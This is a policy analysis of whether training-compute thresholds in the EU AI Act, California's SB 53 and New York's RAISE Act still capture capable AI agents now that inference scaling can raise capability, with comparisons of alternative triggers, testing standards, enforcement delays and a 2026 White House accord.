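Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters, using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the American threshold. It sells the model as an agent that may use 1 million tokens per task, then raises the limit to 100 million. By the usual formula, a task that needs the whole budget now takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. After 50 million such tasks, the agents have used 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the threshold. The state laws still don't apply to the model, because its training compute hasn't changed.

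If the developer instead keeps the token budget the same and adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL, total compute rises by 17% to 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the laws apply. The table compares the two changes, using a model one tenth as large for the EU's lower threshold.

| Change | Duties in the EU, starting from 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Duties in California, starting from 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | None |
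| 100 times the token budget | The same, unless the Commission designates the model | None |
| 17% more training compute, all RL | Also notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | A report at release and incident reports; also a framework and risk assessments if revenue is above $500 million |

California encourages developers to report critical incidents with models below the threshold, but they don't have to.

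A larger token budget may not trigger a new report, even for a model that is already above the threshold. SB 53 requires one when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but it lets each large developer set its own criteria for what that means, which it must explain in its framework. Because a larger token budget doesn't change the model's parameters, a developer could decide that the agent needs no new report, even if it can now do much longer tasks.

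### Does inference undermine the threshold?

A threshold based on training compute works only if training compute is a good guide to capability. If developers can also raise capability by running a model for longer, a model below the threshold may perform like one above it. Ord described this problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025 and revised the argument that October in a technical report for GovAI, a research organisation.

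Ord uses a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI that ten times more inference compute helps about as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. This implies that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 5.6 times more pretraining, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's range. By Epoch AI's estimate, the hundredfold inference budget in the worked example would be worth 9 to 100 times more pretraining, so the model could perform like one trained with 8 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

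Such long runs would be too expensive for most people to use every day, but they are still a risk because someone planning an attack may need only a few good results. Ord mentions scale-ups of 100,000 times on a small number of important tasks.

The argument's weak point is the conversion, which predates reasoning models and holds only until performance levels off. Ord acknowledges that performance often levels off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten, and on some tests in McFadyen and colleagues' study it did so much sooner. But the same study found that several models kept improving on hacking tasks at very large inference budgets. The argument is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, which SB 53 includes among its catastrophic risks when they happen without meaningful human oversight.

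Ord also worries about models that developers keep for themselves. A company can use long runs of one model to produce training data for the next. The EU would count that compute toward its threshold for oversight, but he notes that the threshold takes effect only when the company puts a model on the EU market. Outsiders might not learn how capable the company's internal agents had become. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so they may inform officials but not the public.

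### Why keep thresholds at all?

Ord doesn't think regulators should necessarily abandon compute thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also do better when they run for longer, so the most capable agents will probably still come from the largest training runs. A threshold can identify their developers even if it ranks smaller models badly.

Regulators can also apply a compute threshold early and easily, because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the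 law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two, but outsiders find it harder to verify because leading developers rarely publish how much they use.

It is acceptable for a threshold to miss some models if a second check can catch them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer can contest the presumption for a model above it. The California and New York laws have no equivalent, and their thresholds are fixed until legislators change them, so Ord's objection is more serious there than in Europe.

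Inference scaling is an even more serious problem for a ban. Ruiloba Portilla studied it in connection with a proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10²² FLOP and get approval for them. The threshold is the main safeguard in such a treaty. If a permitted model could do what the ban was supposed to prevent when run for longer, extra paperwork for developers would not solve the problem.

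### Should the number go up or down?

Inference compute is a reason to lower training-compute thresholds, but the EU has faced more pressure to raise its own. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 50 times the EU's threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. France and Germany had already pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, but had not committed to one by April 2026.

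Raising the threshold would have a drawback, because methods keep improving. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for text prediction, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable, even as the threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the leaders.

Whether a law's compute threshold should rise over time depends on the law's purpose. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the law is meant to watch the leading developers, but stay fixed or fall if it is meant to prevent a particular kind of harm. California's legislators chose the first purpose in SB 53, and acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

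California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, though legislators would still have to adopt them. An earlier bill, the California Assembly's *SB 1047*, would have had a new state body set the compute figure itself from 2027, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the office that will administer it to write rules, and requires that office to report every year from January 2028 with any changes it recommends to the act.

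### Other ways to choose who is covered

A law could classify models by test results instead of compute. The EU already does this in principle. Under its AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* quotes the Act as defining these by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to have them. This approach could cover an agent whose ability comes from a large token budget, if the testers also used a large budget. Ord suggests that regulators assume large budgets when they test.

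Tests can't identify a dangerous model before someone has built it, and they run out of hard tasks, as METR's original suite did in 2026. Someone also has to decide which results indicate systemic risk. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. Those criteria would help more with agents than a new compute threshold would.

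Another option is to regulate developers by size, which avoids having to classify each model. California and New York use the $500 million revenue test this way for their stricter duties. But a new company can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it has any customers. It would then have to publish the basic report but not a safety framework. Both laws also apply the revenue test only to developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a large company without one has no duties under either.

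New York's original act covered developers whose total spending on compute exceeded $100 million, provided that at least one frontier model had cost over $5 million. A threshold on total spending can catch a company that spreads its work over many training runs. A broader version could count all research compute, including the unreleased experiments and internal agents that a threshold for single models misses. Outsiders would have trouble checking that figure, because a company would have to separate research from other work that uses the same chips.

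Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* suggests that future rules might count the compute used in both development and deployment. That would make widely used models look dangerous even when they are weak, because a weak chatbot that answers a billion short questions can use more inference compute than a strong agent that spends a week on one attack. A better measure would be the most compute that a model can use productively on one task.

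| Trigger | Does the developer know before training? | Does a larger token budget affect it? | Who might it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | No | Small models that run for a long time |
| Tested capability | No | Yes, if testers use one | Models that testers did not push hard enough |
| Revenue | Yes | No | Well-funded companies with few customers |
| Total research compute | Mostly | Only for the company's own research | Efficient developers and people who run others' models |

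Ord considers a mixed rule that would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to make use of long runs. He notes that this would blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful. By late 2026 most serious agents would probably have been trained this way, so in practice the rule might lower the threshold a hundredfold. The EU combines a compute filter with a power to designate models, which seems a better design if the Commission uses that power.

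### Testing standards

Once a law covers a model, the law's usefulness depends on how the developer tests the model. SB 53 leaves most testing decisions to the developer. A large developer must explain how it defines dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators and what would make it update its framework, but the law doesn't set a token budget, a scaffold or a retesting schedule. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further by requiring them to account for inference compute, according to Ord.

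Some company frameworks have included a schedule for testing models. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Both companies have since revised these documents. The time limits were useful because they could prompt new tests even when training compute had barely changed. But *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that both the AI Act and companies' scaling policies are still based on the assumption that capability depends mainly on training.

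Independent evaluators such as METR and AISI pay more attention to scaffolds and token budgets. On AISI's hacking tasks, a larger token budget made the best models' 80% time horizon seven times as long. A developer that tested only at the smaller budget could report in good faith that its agent was unreliable on half-day tasks, even though a customer could get reliable results from the same agent by paying for a larger budget.

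A test result can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change. A better scaffold can have the same effect as a larger budget, and anyone can write one after a model's release. A useful safety result would include the scaffold, the budget, and whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. The developer would test again when the scaffold or budget changed substantially. Running the tests again need not cost much. At AISI's average of $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. Building good tasks and having experts study the results would cost far more.

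### Rules and releases

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. By November 2026 it was about 40 hours, and the act was still not in force. In that time, Anthropic alone had moved from Claude Opus 4.5 through Opus 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 to Fable 5.2. The table shows how much time horizons would grow during several delays like this one, at METR's long-run growth rate and at its most recent rate. The figures are only a rough guide to the growth in risk, because METR measures time horizons on software and similar tasks.

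| Rule | Wait | Length | Growth with 7-month doubling | Growth with 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signature to start, September 2025 to January 2026 | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| New York RAISE Act | Signature to start, December 2025 to January 2027 | 12 months | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Entry into force to enforcement, August 2024 to August 2026 | 24 months | 11-fold | 100-fold |
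| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponement, August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 months | 5-fold | 22-fold |

A test of the best model at the time of signing would therefore be a poor guide to the models on sale when the RAISE Act takes effect. The act requires developers to publish a new report with every new frontier model, so it doesn't depend on such a test. The long wait is a bigger problem for the EU's number, which dates from 2023.

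The "high-risk" duties in the last row depend on what people use a system for, regardless of how much compute went into it. They would apply, for example, to an agent that sorts job applications, and they include requirements for documentation, human oversight and robustness. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The European Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026), less than seven weeks before most of the duties were due to start. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

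Legislators can also weaken a law while companies wait for it. Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Cooley, the amended act no longer requires developers to get a yearly independent audit or forbids them to release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also added some duties, including the report for each new model and a requirement to report incidents within 24 hours when they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

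### The White House Accord

The federal government has moved faster by relying on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though its signatories called it "morally binding", and that federal legislation could follow. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

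The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates that it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
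| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's last deadline comes four months after the signing, which is roughly how long the time horizon takes to double at the latest rate. That is far quicker than the EU or New York. Because the accord covers named companies, applying it also doesn't require knowing how much compute went into each model. But it does not bind other developers, and the companies set their own minimum standards.

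The accord also brings back a weaker form of the audits that New York dropped in March. The original RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and publish the findings with sensitive parts removed. The White House's deadlines only require companies to hire an auditor. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one in December and release several new models before the first audit is complete. The accord's promises could also replace state laws instead of adding to them, since Cooley reported in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state rules on AI. California's law remains in force unless Congress or the courts act.
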